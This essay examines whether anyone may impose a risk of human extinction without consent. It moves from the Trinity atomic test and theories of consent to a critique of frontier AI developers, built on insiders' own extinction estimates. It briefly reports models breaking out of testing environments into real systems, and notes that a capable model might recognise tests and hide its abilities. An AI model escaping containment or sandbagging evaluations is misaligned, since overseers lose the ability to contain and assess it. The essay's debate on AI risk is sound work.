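Unanimous consent would be almost impossible to get, even if nearly everyone were cooperative. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about one in 3,000. A single refusal would be enough to stop a vaccine programme or a dam. Stopping the dam would also leave people exposed to a risk of flooding that they never agreed to.

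Before asking for consent, someone would have to list the people affected, which is easy for a surgical operation and nearly impossible for a power station. A yes-or-no question may also be too narrow. Villagers who may only accept or refuse a bridge cannot ask for it to be built half a mile upstream. Similarly, a vote on whether to hold the Trinity test in July would have left out the options of waiting for a better calculation or asking an outsider to check the existing one.

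Philosophers have tried to keep some role for consent without giving everyone a veto. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, describes informed consent as a proposed way to make technological risks legitimate, and asks how far the comparison with medicine holds. Häggström also cites Jukka Varelius on the general problem. One possible solution is to let people opt out where the arrangement allows it, and otherwise to give each person influence in proportion to what they have at stake. A family that would lose its house to a new road would then have more say than a commuter who would save five minutes.

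Giving people a say according to what they stand to lose works for roads because people have different things to lose. With extinction, nearly everyone stands to lose the same thing. If a risk to their lives entitles people to a veto, any one person can again block the project. If it entitles them only to a vote, everyone has an equal vote, and those who are outvoted must live with a danger they rejected.

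Wong (2015), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines three models of consent for projects that would deliberately alter the climate, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. People give explicit consent by saying yes. They give implied consent by what they do, as when a passenger boards a bus and thereby agrees to pay the fare. Hypothetical consent means that they would agree if someone asked them and they understood the question.

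Implied consent would not have justified the Trinity test, because a farmer in Brazil could not avoid the risk to the atmosphere the way a passenger can stay off a bus, and did not know the risk existed. Hypothetical consent looks more promising, but doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient after a car crash because the patient cannot answer. That reason does not apply to the surgeon with the hernia patient or to a government that chooses not to ask the public.

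Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further and argue that others can override a refusal to consent to cooling the planet. They are responding to a worsening climate, in which doing nothing is also dangerous. Their reasoning applies to Trinity only if cancelling or postponing the test would have been dangerous on a roughly similar scale.

### Fair exchange and reasonable rejection

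Another approach is to ask whether people get something fair in return for the risks they bear. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would willingly join a pool of ordinary risks. For example, a driver endangers pedestrians but is sometimes a pedestrian himself. Each person accepts some danger from the others in exchange for the freedom to endanger them too. Hansson has proposed a similar test, under which a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

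This explains the toast and the school run better than a bare threshold does, although Nozick noticed that it is unfair to children who die before they are old enough to impose risks on others. Trinity was different because only one country could set off an atomic bomb in July 1945, so nobody else gained a matching freedom. People in neutral countries may have benefited from an Allied victory, but they had not agreed to risk their lives in return for it.

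Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it. This test doesn't require everyone's actual agreement, so a man who unreasonably opposes a hospital out of spite could not veto it.

Whether contractualists would allow a small risk then depends on whether they judge each person's complaint by the risk beforehand or by the harm if things go wrong. Beforehand, each person might face a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is no more than people accept for minor conveniences. Contractualists generally do not add up the complaints of different people, so nobody would have a strong complaint, despite the 8,000 expected deaths. If contractualists consider the harm if things go wrong, every victim has an overwhelming complaint. But the same reasoning might forbid flying, because the victim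 of any plane crash also has an overwhelming complaint.

Smith retells an example of McCarthy's that shows the danger of considering only each person's risk. A man can dump toxic waste in a pond, which exposes one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million chance. A rule that ignores small individual risks favours the river, although the chance that somebody downstream is harmed is about 63 percent if the risks are independent. Such a rule would also ignore a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, because each person's risk would be just as small.

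Contractualism is more useful for judging how the decision was made. The farmer in Brazil might have no reasonable objection to a tiny risk approved through an open and careful process, but he could reasonably reject a principle that let the people who wanted the test judge the danger alone and keep it secret.

### When the harm is extinction

Ordinary risky projects leave people some protection even when nobody has asked for their consent. A family can move away from a chemical plant, and a miner can demand higher wages or find other work. But nobody can get away from a danger to the whole planet.

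Compensation doesn't work either. Nozick thought a society could forbid a risky act, allow it if those harmed receive compensation, or allow it if everyone exposed is paid whether or not they come to harm. Extinction rules out compensating only those harmed, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Paying everyone in advance is at least possible in principle, and if each of 8 billion people accepted ten dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of death, the bill would be 80 billion dollars. But Nozick thought the best way to find a fair price was to let people negotiate it, and some would refuse at any price.

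Societies also tolerate dangerous technologies because they learn from accidents. After an air crash, investigators find the fault and engineers change the design. The designers of Castle Bravo survived the test and so learned that they had been wrong about lithium-7. If the threshold for accepting a risk of extinction is too high, no one will survive the first accident to lower it.

Future people are a harder case because they cannot be asked, yet they would lose their whole lives. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that it is confused to object that future people have not consented. He is writing about changes to human genes that parents would pass on, and he argues that informed consent gives no reason to restrict them, since nobody can obtain the consent of people who do not exist, whichever choice they make. Calling off a project affects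 future generations without their agreement just as carrying it out does. Anyone who wants to count their loss, as Ord and Kent do, needs to argue separately that it would be bad for humanity to end.

### Whether one country can decide for the rest

If it is impossible to get every individual's consent, perhaps voters can authorise the risk collectively through an election instead. Democracies regularly take risks that some voters oppose, and the losing side usually accepts the result because they had a vote and may win next time.

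In 1945 the United States had about 140 million people, roughly 6 percent of the world's population. Even if all of them had understood the risk of ignition and voted for the test, they would have been accepting a risk of death for the other 94 percent, who could not vote on the test or in any later American election.

States often endanger foreigners, for example by building reactors near borders or polluting shared rivers. But the neighbours can usually sue, retaliate or press for a treaty, which gives them some influence over how much risk they bear. As with wartime minefields, they have that influence only if they know about the danger.

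It is less clear who could have agreed to the test on the world's behalf. Fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco three weeks before Trinity, but the UN did not exist until October. Even then, each of the five permanent members of its Security Council could veto any important decision. A world body that can authorise a risk needs a rule that binds a reluctant minority. Otherwise one member's refusal can block a decision that all the others support, just as one person's refusal could if all eight billion people had to agree.

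### The unilateralist's curse

The case for shared decisions does not depend entirely on consent. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought about two dozen rabbits to Australia to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his story to illustrate a problem that can arise even among people who care only about the common good.

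When several people can each take the same step alone, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them decides that it is a good idea. Everybody's judgment is sometimes wrong. If the step is in fact harmful, the person who takes it is likely to be the one who has made the largest mistake. With *n* people, each of whom has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe:

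*chance that at least one of them goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If five laboratories each have an independent 20 percent chance of mistakenly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. This can happen even if none of them is reckless.

The same arithmetic works against vetoes. If any one of the five can block a step, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe step to be dangerous, they will block a safe step 67 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the dead god Baldr could return if everything in the world wept for him, and a single giantess refused. A majority vote does much better than either extreme:

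| Rule for five decision-makers | Chance that a dangerous step goes ahead | Chance that a safe step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 6% |
| All must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

These figures assume that the five make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same calculation, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that a dangerous step goes ahead is 20 percent under every rule, the same as if one of them decided alone.

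Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. Even without talking to one another, they can correct for the curse by treating the others' restraint as evidence. In one four-person version of the model, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. In 1974, American microbiologists instead agreed to suspend work on recombining DNA from different organisms until they could settle the safety rules at a conference the following February.

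National laws do not remove the unilateralist's curse when an action's effects cross borders. If each of twenty countries decides for itself whether to cool the planet, the most enthusiastic one will decide for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that everyone affected should vote, not only those able to act. They imagine a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions affected are against. They leave the question open, but a vote among the three would plainly ignore the objections of almost everyone affected.

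The unilateralist's curse is a weaker objection to the Trinity test than to the race that led to it. In July 1945 only one project could explode a bomb, so the decision could not fall to the most optimistic of several rivals. There had been such a group of rivals in 1939, when Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos, realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first decided to tell nobody, and correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. He changed his mind when war broke out, because of Germany, and Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting the British bomb project.

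The best-known counterexample that Bostrom and colleagues discuss is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so the principle of conformity would seem to have required him to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote that included the public might have come out differently. They also concede that rebels acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, a point that the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But when a leaker turns out to be wrong, others can usually survive the damage. The historical record of successful rebels provides little evidence about steps that might kill everyone, because nobody would have survived to record a failure.

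### Small groups with unusual values

The unilateralist's curse concerns mistakes about facts, but a small group can also go wrong because it wants different things from everyone else. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes this criticism of the academic study of human extinction, which produced much of the research on acceptable thresholds. The paper argues that the field relies too heavily on three beliefs: that humans should develop into something beyond human, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total happiness, and that the far future matters more than the present.

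These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the idea of the unilateralist's curse and is the main target of this criticism, defined the worst class of disasters to include a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. That definition puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of peaceful and fair life on Earth without much new technology. Someone who accepts it might take a sizeable risk of extinction to avoid stagnation. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not see the two outcomes as remotely equivalent.

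Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that the beliefs are rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted the broad family of moral theories to which the happiness principle belongs. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the first belief, found that 90 percent were men. The researchers work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and wealthy donors pay for much of the work. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that none of this shows the researchers' values are wrong, and they want far more research into what the wider public thinks. They argue that because philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let "a tiny minority" with one outlook have special influence over the fate of the species.

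The scientists at Los Alamos had no such theory, but they were unrepresentative in another way, because they had spent up to three years trying to make the project succeed. Cremer and Kemp's argument implies that physicists like them should make Konopinski's calculation, but not Compton's choice of how much risk to accept.

### What Ellsberg's principle would have to require

To be defensible, Ellsberg's principle has to drop both his limit of zero risk and the requirement that every individual consent. It could say that nobody may knowingly take an avoidable step with a credible chance of causing human extinction unless a body representing the people at risk has heard the evidence and the doubts and approved the step beforehand.

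Requiring consent only for "credible" dangers excludes cases like making toast or a chance meeting in Sarajevo, but it also lets people who want to go ahead claim that their project's danger is not credible. The first requirement is therefore that someone with no stake in the project should check that claim. If the checkers agree that the only remaining doubt is the kind that applies to any calculation, the project needs no special permission. Under this rule, Bethe would not have had to hold a world vote on an idea he had already refuted.

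If a credible chance of global catastrophe remains, more than one country has to approve the project. Approval cannot require unanimity, because any single government could then block it, but it should require much more than a bare majority. Wrongly approving a project that causes extinction is worse than wrongly blocking a useful one, although the table above treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A country can usually restart a wrongly delayed project the next year, so it is reasonable to accept more wrongly blocked projects in exchange for a lower risk of extinction.

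An emergency might justify acting without approval, just as it allows McCarthy's patient to take the drug. A government that expected Hitler to have atomic bombs within months might have had no time to ask for approval and no safe way to do so. But the patient must afterwards replace the drug and explain why he took it, and he may not keep taking it once he has recovered. By the same reasoning, the government would have to review its decision when the emergency ended, in May 1945, and publish the safety argument as soon as secrecy was no longer necessary.

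Ellsberg might have rejected this version as too permissive, since it would let a large enough majority risk everyone else's lives. It would still have required more of the Manhattan Project than anyone did at the time, starting with an outside opinion on the calculation and a frank account of the remaining doubts for Truman and the British.

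## The objection applied to AI developers

The Los Alamos scientists did not tell the public that anyone had wondered whether their bomb would end the world. Some of the people who now build the most capable AI systems say openly that their work might kill everyone, and they keep doing it. To their critics, this makes frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time) harder to defend than the physicists of 1945. The critics' argument runs as follows:

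1. People who run and staff these companies say there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone.
2. They continue to build more capable AI.
3. The people who would die have not agreed to the risk, and neither has any body that represents them.
4. Except perhaps in an emergency, nobody may knowingly expose others to a serious risk of death without such agreement.
5. So the developers are acting wrongly.

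The first premise is about what the developers believe, so the critics don't need a forecast of their own. If a man posts a parcel that he thinks has a one-in-ten chance of containing a bomb, a colleague who is sure it is harmless can still tell him he was wrong to post it.

But if the post office has X-rayed the parcel and seen the socks, the man's belief gives it no reason to evacuate the building. Similarly, the argument can show that developers are acting badly by their own standards without showing that anyone is in danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. He could accept the whole argument and still see no reason for a government to shut the companies down over the risk of extinction. A government deciding whether to intervene therefore has to judge how accurate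 the developers' estimates are.

### The taxi driver who asks

Häggström makes the argument at length in the paper where he also criticises Aaronson's "Faust parameter". He asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the impatient driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

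Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote in August 2025. He notes that nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe, that the stakes are far larger than four lives and five minutes, and that the driver at least asks. He writes that Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks each of these three differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

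He is plainly right about asking for consent, but the number of people at risk matters less than he suggests. The AI risk covers two billion times as many people as the taxi risk, but the benefit might too. If GPT-5 saved everyone on Earth five minutes, each person would get the same bad trade-off as a taxi passenger, and if it helped cure a common disease, they would get a better one. The AI case is worse mainly because many of the people at risk would gain little or nothing from GPT-5, and extinction would leave no survivors or later generations.

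The lack of a known probability could also support either side, since the true chance of catastrophe might be far below 1 percent. Häggström answers that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. His estimate of the current risk was well into double-digit percentages.

Häggström also finds a precedent for Altman's choice in Trinity. The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition ends by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concludes that the model "is probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but adds that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". In both cases, Häggström writes, the people in charge went ahead regardless.

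Häggström describes the test as going ahead despite the report's inconclusive ending, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller dated their report thirteen months after the test, so that part of the parallel fails. Scientists also often end reports by asking for more research. The difference in findings is more revealing. The 1946 report found a huge margin of safety for a fission bomb, whereas OpenAI's "probably not yet" gave no margin and implied that a later model might be capable.

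Each passenger in the taxi can veto the jump, but Häggström does not want to give eight billion people the same power, because a single refusal could then stop almost any large project. He demands "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he saw neither condition met.

He thinks the companies would need this consent even if their plans succeeded, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society. This is a weaker reason than the risk of death, because people can still retrain, strike or pass new laws after a technology has changed their jobs. Steam engines and personal computers also transformed work, and no electorate approved them in advance.

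### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI developer Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 (Fortune, 2026).

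According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He was therefore making both of Ellsberg's complaints, that the gamble is a bad one and that the wrong people are taking it.

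The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than any human to pursue the goals its makers intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

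Hubinger's reply matters more to the argument than Coxon's resignation. Someone who has just quit in protest may exaggerate what former colleagues believe, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's standing. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, was responsible for the research in question, and had strong professional reasons to play the danger down. Two of his colleagues also supported Coxon's account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the people with the most power to stop development are also the most concerned about its danger.

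By mid-September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Public Citizen, a consumer group, took up the warnings in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accused the companies of disregarding public safety and suggested that Congress should act.

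Lichtenberg suggests that the warning spread partly because Americans had already turned against data centres and electricity bills, and partly because people tend to believe what they see others repeating. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so the attention doesn't make this one more likely to be true.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since Anthropic was weeks away from a possible share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon denied this, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That answers the charge against him, but not against those who stayed. If their estimates were insincere, the argument would lose its first premise, but the companies' staff would have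 frightened the public with a danger they did not believe in.

### What insiders' numbers refer to

Other prominent people in AI had given figures like Hubinger's for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several of them.

| Person | Position | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
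| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Founder of the AI company xAI | Up to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |

These estimates are not directly comparable. Amodei's 25 percent is for things going "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship or a pandemic with survivors, so it should not be read as his estimate of the chance that everyone dies. Axios describes Hinton's figure as a chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg describes it as a chance of catastrophe. Only Hubinger's estimate gives a deadline.

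Some insiders have warned of catastrophe without giving a probability. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May of that year he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the week Coxon resigned. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

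Researchers with less at stake have also taken the danger seriously. Nolan reports that in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about this happening because humans lost control of advanced AI. These answers are at best rough impressions, since a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause.

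This vagueness does not undermine the critics' argument, because its first premise is only that developers think the chance is serious. If an engineer told passengers that their plane had "something like a 5 to 25 percent chance" of crashing, admitting that the figure was imprecise would not reassure them.

### Revolvers, fertiliser and burgers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on Earth. He thought the heads of the biggest companies understood the danger, but said it was up to world leaders, who could act together, to stop the AI arms race. NDTV published the interview as *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*.

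A six-chambered revolver with one bullet has about a 17 percent chance of firing, so the comparison is not extreme relative to the figures in the table above. It also fits Smith's distinction between abnormal harms and merely improbable ones. Trinity was like the toaster in his example, which is dangerous only if something goes wrong. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, losing control of it would be more like the revolver firing, because nothing would have to malfunction.

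AI developers would also die in the catastrophe they describe, which is some evidence that they believe the benefits are worth the risk. But their willingness to risk their own lives gives them no right to risk anyone else's.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* focuses on public permission. It notes that Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but says that OpenAI never created the board. Altman said that if he were not involved, he would wonder why these people got "to decide what happens to me". The essay then imagines the chief executive of a fertiliser company announcing that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. It suggests that the police would intervene in such a case, or if the head of McDonald's said that everyone who eats its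 burgers in the coming year has a 25 percent chance of dropping dead.

These examples show how strange it is for a business to make such an announcement and open as usual the next morning. But the burger comparison treats Amodei's 25 percent as the chance that everyone dies, and burgers offer no benefit that could justify a serious risk. AI is worse in one respect, because people can choose not to eat the burgers, while those who never use a chatbot would die with everyone else.

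The essay mixes the risk of extinction with a long list of other grievances, including low-quality videos, data centres and the effect of chatbots on vulnerable people. Many of these may be good reasons for regulation, but a company needs some kind of permission to endanger people's lives, whereas it does not ordinarily need a vote to sell something they dislike.

The magazine Current Affairs reaches a more sweeping conclusion in the title of *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Like the argument above, it starts from the makers' own belief, but it condemns the product itself, so a public vote for the product would not justify it. Taken literally, the title also sets the acceptable risk at zero, as Ellsberg sometimes did. The magazine also objects to giving private companies so much power over the future when AI risks many kinds of catastrophe besides extinction.

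### Zhao's comparison with Trinity

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from the day of publication, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Coxon and Hubinger both signed.

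Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, commented that American companies could probably coordinate with one another and that an arms race with China was the bigger threat. He wrote that the Manhattan Project went ahead with the Trinity test even though its scientists thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere. He feared that international competition would lead people to take "terribly excessive safety risks" with AI too, possibly ending in the "general disempowerment of humanity".

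The reply is that Zhao has the history wrong. The scientists worried about nitrogen fusing, not oxygen burning. More importantly, by July 1945 their calculations had very probably ruled ignition out. On this account, the project continued because competent people had investigated the alarm and found it false.

This correction about the test is mostly right, although the scientists had not asked an outsider to check their work. But Zhao was writing about how a race affects people's judgment, and he could have used a better example from three years earlier. Compton later recalled that in the summer of 1942 he and Oppenheimer agreed to keep working without a firm answer, because Germany might be ahead. They were only doing research then and had no bomb to explode, but fear of a rival had already made them unwilling to wait.

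The correction also doesn't help AI developers. The more completely Bethe had settled the question, the worse they compare with the Manhattan Project. If the project refused to explode anything until its physicists had an answer, it met a standard that AI companies have not met.

### A government project and private companies

The objection is stronger against AI companies than against the Manhattan Project, partly because the project answered to an elected president and the companies answer to their owners. Roosevelt had some authority to accept a risk on behalf of Americans, though not Brazilians, and nobody has given Altman or Amodei even that. The number of companies also strengthens the objection. Only one project could set off an atomic bomb in July 1945, but several companies can now build frontier AI, so the decision to go ahead can fall to whichever of them is most optimistic.

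On the other hand, a government can regulate, inspect or close a company, and citizens can press it to do so, whereas nobody outside a small official circle could have stopped Groves. But a government that has not yet passed a law against the companies' work has not necessarily considered and authorised it, and Russell's complaint is that governments have neglected the question.

### One test and many releases

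Trinity was a single event, whereas AI companies release one model after another. Within seconds of the Trinity test, the people watching knew that the air had not ignited. With AI, Häggström warns that the risks can add up, but a gradual approach also gives people chances to learn. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, and both companies paused some of their evaluations in response. The scientists at Los Alamos had no smaller accident that might have warned them about the atmosphere.

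This makes catastrophe easier to avoid if the dangerous systems resemble the earlier ones and the companies act on what they learn. It also lets developers stop and seek approval before each new model, so they cannot use a lack of opportunity as an excuse.

It is hard to say exactly when AI developers should ask for the public's consent. Waiting until a model is ready for release, the obvious time to ask, could be too late. The models that broke out in 2026 were still in testing. Häggström had argued in 2025 that a company has to run a model internally to test it, and that this may already be dangerous.

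### Physics and guesswork

Konopinski and his colleagues knew which process they feared, so where they lacked a measurement, they could assume the worst and check whether the reaction still died out. AI developers have no comparable method. Nobody can identify quantities in a future AI system to compare as the physicists compared heating with cooling, and Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgment rather than a calculated result.

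Companies test their models for dangerous abilities instead, such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons. Häggström gives two more reasons to doubt these tests. No finite number of them can cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable enough model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The physicists behind the first atomic test did not face the second problem, because nitrogen fuses at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. In a comment on the July statement, Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, similarly wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

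The lack of a method weakens the critics' case in one respect, because a critic who treats a 10 percent estimate as a measurement claims more than the evidence supports. Axios notes that such an estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

But not knowing how large the danger is is a poor defence for going ahead. Someone who finds a revolver and can't tell whether it is loaded should not point it at a stranger and pull the trigger. The Los Alamos scientists' best defence was that judging the danger was a technical job and they were the people qualified to do it. AI researchers who have no agreed way to judge the danger have a much weaker claim that everyone else should defer to them.

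### A secret kept and a risk announced

AI developers do better than Los Alamos on this point. Ellsberg complained that nobody outside a small circle could weigh the danger of Trinity or object to it. With AI, anyone can read Hubinger's estimate, and millions of people have objected. Employees can also resign and explain why, as Coxon did, whereas Rotblat was threatened with punishment if he told his Los Alamos colleagues why he was leaving.

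Announcing a risk is still different from getting permission for it. If the surgeon in the hernia operation woke the patient, explained the danger of removing the growth, and then removed it without waiting for an answer, the patient would know more but would be wronged just as much. Because the companies discuss the risk openly, they also can't use the excuse that consulting the public would give away a military secret.

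They have not disclosed everything, either. In his comment on the July statement, Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called for more transparency about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally. He wrote that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. He also noted that OpenAI says democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of progress. That position comes close to accepting the critics' fourth premise.

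### Three in a million and one in ten

The objection is stronger against AI developers mainly because the risk is larger. Compton reportedly would have stopped the bomb if the chance of catastrophe were above about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is more than 30,000 times that, and five times the 2 percent that Aaronson was willing to accept. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Ellsberg had to defend the demanding view that even a tiny chance was too much, while critics of AI companies who use the insiders' own estimates need only argue that a one in ten chance is too much.

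Anyone applying the objection to AI developers should distinguish one company's risk from the total. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, counting anything that any developer might build in that time. He did not say that Anthropic, or its next model, had a 10 percent chance of doing so. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the total risk might barely fall because its competitors would carry on, and the companies' defenders emphasize this point.

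Still, the objection does not depend on the risk being as high as 10 percent. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high and one company's work accounts for only a hundredth of the remaining risk, that company would still be imposing a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. That chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths and is more than thirty times the limit Compton reportedly set.

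## How AI developers and their defenders answer

People who defend AI developers tend to argue that stopping would be worse than going on, or that the danger is too small to need anyone's agreement. They seldom say that the public has agreed to a one-in-ten chance of dying. Since September 2026, the developers themselves have also been asking governments to restrain them.

### Rivals would build it anyway

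Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he helped found the company on the theory that it could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" if Anthropic did not exist. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or simply "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

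Amodei calls his method a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that others will copy it. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

This defence works only if the total risk is lower with Anthropic than without it. Being more careful than its competitors is not enough. If four companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, a fifth company with a 1 percent chance raises the total risk by joining them, unless its presence makes the others safer.

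| What happens | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The fifth company stays out | 7.8% |
| It joins, and the others carry on as before | 8.7% |
| It joins and drives one of the others out of business | 6.8% |
| It joins, and its example cuts the others' risk to 1.5% each | 6.8% |
| It joins, and the others hurry to keep up, at 2.5% each | 10.5% |

Although the newcomer in the second row is the safest company, it has still made everyone less safe. It could truthfully say it deserved the least blame, but that would not help the people it endangered.

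Amodei acknowledges a tension. He writes that a leading company can pull the others up with more force, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, disagrees. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out their exchange. Calvin listed things Anthropic had done in the previous year that seemed to intensify the race, including making deals for $500 billion of computing power and forming a team to design its own chips. Anthropic had also rewritten its safety policy, dropping a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk.

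Amodei replied by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill. It had backed a California safety law, put strict safeguards against biological weapons on its models, delayed the release of one called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He called the chips and computing deals ordinary business and conceded that some of Calvin's other examples were mistakes.

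Amodei's list is decent evidence that he means what he says. But the defence depends on what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. There is some sign of the influence he hopes for. In September he promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and later that month the leading companies signed an accord at the White House that recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

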